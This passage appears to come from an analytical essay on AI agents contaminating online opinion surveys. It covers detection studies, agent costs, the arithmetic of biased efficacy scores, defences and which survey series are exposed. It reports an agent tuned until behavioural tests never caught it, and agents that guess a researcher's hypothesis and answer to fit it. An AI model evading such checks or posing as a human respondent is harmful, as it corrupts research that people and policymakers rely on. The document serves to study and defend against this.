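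The three MTurk figures (16, 41 and 84 percent) measure different things, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. Gordon's software was designed to detect answers that no human had written, Zhang's tests flagged any behaviour unusual for a person, and Xu and Malkin counted people who had used AI for at least one open answer. The samples also came from different months.

### What an agent costs

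The tests detected all six agents whose designers didn't know what the survey contained. A seventh designer knew every test and could practise on the survey, and the tests never detected the final version of that designer's agent. But the agent took 22.5 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 for a human, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Zhang and colleagues think this makes large-scale fraud by undetected agents unlikely for now.

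That argument depends on prices, which may fall. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026), Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues had nine kinds of agent complete a survey 40 times each. Three ran freely available models and software on a single powerful computer, so each extra survey cost only electricity. The others cost between $0.04 and $1.81 per survey. The human participants had received £0.75, roughly a dollar, so eight of the nine agents would have been profitable at that rate, not counting the computer and setup time.

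These agents were cheap, but each kind failed at least one check. No single check reliably caught them all. The agents' answers differed most from those of the 3,242 people in the comparison group on open-ended questions. Zhang's seventh agent was undetectable but expensive, and nobody has yet reported one that is both cheap and undetectable. In *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) expect this protection to weaken, because builders of agents can learn from every published test what to avoid.

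Some commercial agents refuse to take surveys. Xu and Malkin tested three in February 2026, and Google's Gemini agent refused in all 90 attempts. When the survey included an explicit request for the opinions of real people, Claude refused in all 30 attempts and Perplexity's agent completed 7 of 30. Such a request is easy to add, so it makes sense to include one. It won't stop everyone, and the three free agents in the other study never reported using AI.

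### How machine answers would move an efficacy score

If a share *c* of the answers come from machines, then

observed mean = (1 − *c*) × human mean + *c* × machine mean.

The American index of external efficacy was about 22 out of 100 in 2024. Machine answers would average 50 if, for example, the machines always chose the middle answer or agreed and disagreed equally often. If 10 percent of the answers came from such machines and the rest averaged 22, the observed mean would be 0.9 × 22 + 0.1 × 50 = 24.8.

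If contamination rose from zero to 10 percent between two surveys, the index would therefore rise by 2.8 points, and efficacy would appear to be recovering even though nobody felt more influential. The index fell by about one point a year between 2000 and 2024, so this error would offset almost three years of decline. To keep the error below one point, contamination would have to stay under 3.6 percent, which is about the share of agents calculated above for Prolific.

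The machine mean of 50 is an assumption. Agents told to play angry citizens might average 10, and the index would fall to 20.8, exaggerating the decline. The direction of the error is unknown until somebody gives the efficacy questions to the agents people really use. The formula also applies to humans who click at random, whose average on agree/disagree questions should be close to 50. Such people may be more common than agents. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an investigation in which apparent bots turned out to be people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the money.

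Contamination distorts a trend less when its rate stays constant. If 10 percent of the answers come from machines in both surveys and the human mean falls from 22 to 17, the observed mean falls from 24.8 to 20.3. The observed change is in the right direction but a tenth too small.

Fake respondents can distort the results for a small group much more than those for the whole sample. Pollsters who use opt-in panels often set quotas, which gives fraudsters a reason to claim whatever identity is in short supply. Suppose a survey of 2,000 people includes 200 fakes, and 80 of them claim to belong to a minority with a quota of 200. Fakes make up 10 percent of the whole sample but 40 percent of that group. If their average score is 50, they raise the group's average from 22 to 33.2. An analyst might report that the minority now feels more influential than everybody else.

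Zhang and colleagues found a difference between MTurk and in-person participants when they asked, at the end of the survey, how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 in person. After the researchers removed everyone who had failed a test, the MTurk average dropped to 1.22, and the remaining difference was no longer significant. Given the share of respondents removed, their average must have been about 3.9. Some of them may have been humans who use AI in surveys and sincerely see nothing wrong with it, so this isn't a clean measurement of what machines answer.

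### Answers that sound alike

Open questions can show why people feel they have no say, which numeric ratings can't. Language models tend to produce the most typical answer, so they are worst at producing the unusual reasons that researchers might want to discover. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the suspected AI answers to one question were longer than the others (a median of 31 words against 12) and touched on more themes, but resembled each other more. Almost 30 percent of the other participants wanted drone operators to delete their data, but only 11 percent of the suspected AI answers mentioned deletion.

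Suppose 40 of 1,000 people feel powerless because a benefits office never answers its phone. If half the sample has a chatbot write about "lack of transparency" instead, around 20 of the 40 complaints disappear, and an analyst may drop the rest as too few to form a category. The survey would also overstate how much people agree. It would misrepresent people with unusual views the most, even if they use AI no more than anyone else, because the chatbot's typical answer is close to what most other people would have written.

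Tchernichovski and Jacoby suggest using this sameness as a warning sign. If the answers to a question become more alike from year to year, agents may be entering the sample, even if each answer looks normal on its own. But people who read a lot of AI text may also start to write like it, so researchers would need a group of verified humans for comparison here too.

### What each defence stops

| Defence | What it stops | What still gets through | Main cost |
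|---|---|---|---|
| Probability sample | Agents that sign themselves up | An invited person who uses a chatbot or an agent | Much more money and time |
| Face-to-face interview | Practically all AI answers | Very little | Interviewers' pay and travel, and perhaps less frankness |
| Identity checks | One person with many accounts | A verified member who hands the survey to an agent | Privacy, and the loss of people who avoid registers |
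| Behavioural tests with a human baseline | Agents like those the researchers tried | Agents built to pass these particular tests | Constant renewal, and some humans wrongly removed |
| Overlapping modes | Nothing directly, but they can reveal a problem | Small amounts of contamination | Two surveys instead of one |

Identity checks are aimed mainly at the third case. Verasight's *Solving the existential threat of large language models to online survey research* lists the company's requirements for members, including an American mobile number, a match with public records and a consistent location. These requirements make it harder for someone to open 200 accounts, but they don't stop a genuine member from letting an AI agent answer the surveys, which may be one reason why 8.6 percent of Verasight's respondents failed one of Zhang's tests.

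Strict identity checks can also distort surveys of felt influence. Tchernichovski and Jacoby expect undocumented workers and political minorities to be among those who refuse biometric identification. These people probably feel less influential than average, so results from a panel without them would overstate efficacy, even if every member were human.

Behavioural tests raise a similar problem. Anders, Buder and colleagues (2026) point out in *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* that bans on copying and pasting can hinder people who use assistive technology. They also warn that tracking mouse movements and scrolling raises privacy concerns. Researchers should publish results with and without the flagged respondents, since nobody can be sure who was a machine.

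Cheap panels may not save much money. In *The AI agent debate in online research*, Prolific's chief executive Bradley (2026) puts the cost of a respondent who meets a strict quality standard at $8.26 on panels that recruit their own members and $74.43 on marketplaces that resell access to other companies' panels. Prolific recruits its own members, so it has a commercial interest in this comparison.

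Running a survey both online and in person can help detect AI agents because they can answer a web survey but not a face-to-face interview. Results always differ somewhat between the two modes, so researchers have to watch whether the gap changes. If the average score among web respondents rises from 22 to 25 between two elections while the average among people interviewed at home stays at 26, something has probably changed in the web sample. The method isn't very sensitive. With as many interviews as the American National Election Studies conducted in 2016, and a standard deviation of 30 points, it would reliably detect only a change of about 4 points or more. In the example above, a 4-point change would require nearly 15 percent of web respondents to be agents.

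### Which series are exposed

Most of the long decline in Americans' sense of political efficacy predates chatbots, so machine-generated answers can't have distorted that part of the trend. The risk of distortion in later results depends on how people are recruited into the sample and how they answer the survey.

The British Skills and Employment Survey and the European Working Conditions Survey used face-to-face interviews in 2024, so their figures on job control are the least vulnerable of the recent ones to bots and language-model answers. A voice agent could in principle answer Gallup's telephone poll on institutions, but only if Gallup dialed its owner's number.

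The American National Election Studies and the General Social Survey are more exposed to AI respondents than face-to-face interviews are, but less exposed than surveys anyone can join. Both choose whom to invite, so nobody can sign up large numbers of AI agents, but both now let people answer online, the General Social Survey since 2021. Druckman and colleagues consider the threat much greater where an AI can sign itself up, and practically absent in face-to-face interviews. An invited person could still have an AI fill in the web questionnaire. In 2024 the General Social Survey chose at random whether to offer people the web or an interviewer first, which makes it well suited to comparing the modes. Falling response rates remain a bigger problem for both surveys than AI.

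The OECD's trust survey is more exposed because it relies on online volunteers in most countries. The share of its respondents who feel they have a say rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 32 percent in 2025. If 10 percent of the 2025 answers had come from agents that said yes half the time, the true share would have been 30 percent, a small fall from 2021. There is no evidence that this happened, but the published average isn't enough to rule it out.

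Many of the newer studies of AI and felt influence also recruited from opt-in panels, including the British experiment on AI in government, which used Prolific. Machine answers are a smaller threat to experiments than to trends, because random assignment spreads agents evenly across the groups. Agents that ignore the text they are shown only make its effect look smaller. But agents do read the text, and Westwood's agent could guess what the researcher hoped to find. Agents that answered to fit such a guess would make the effect look larger.
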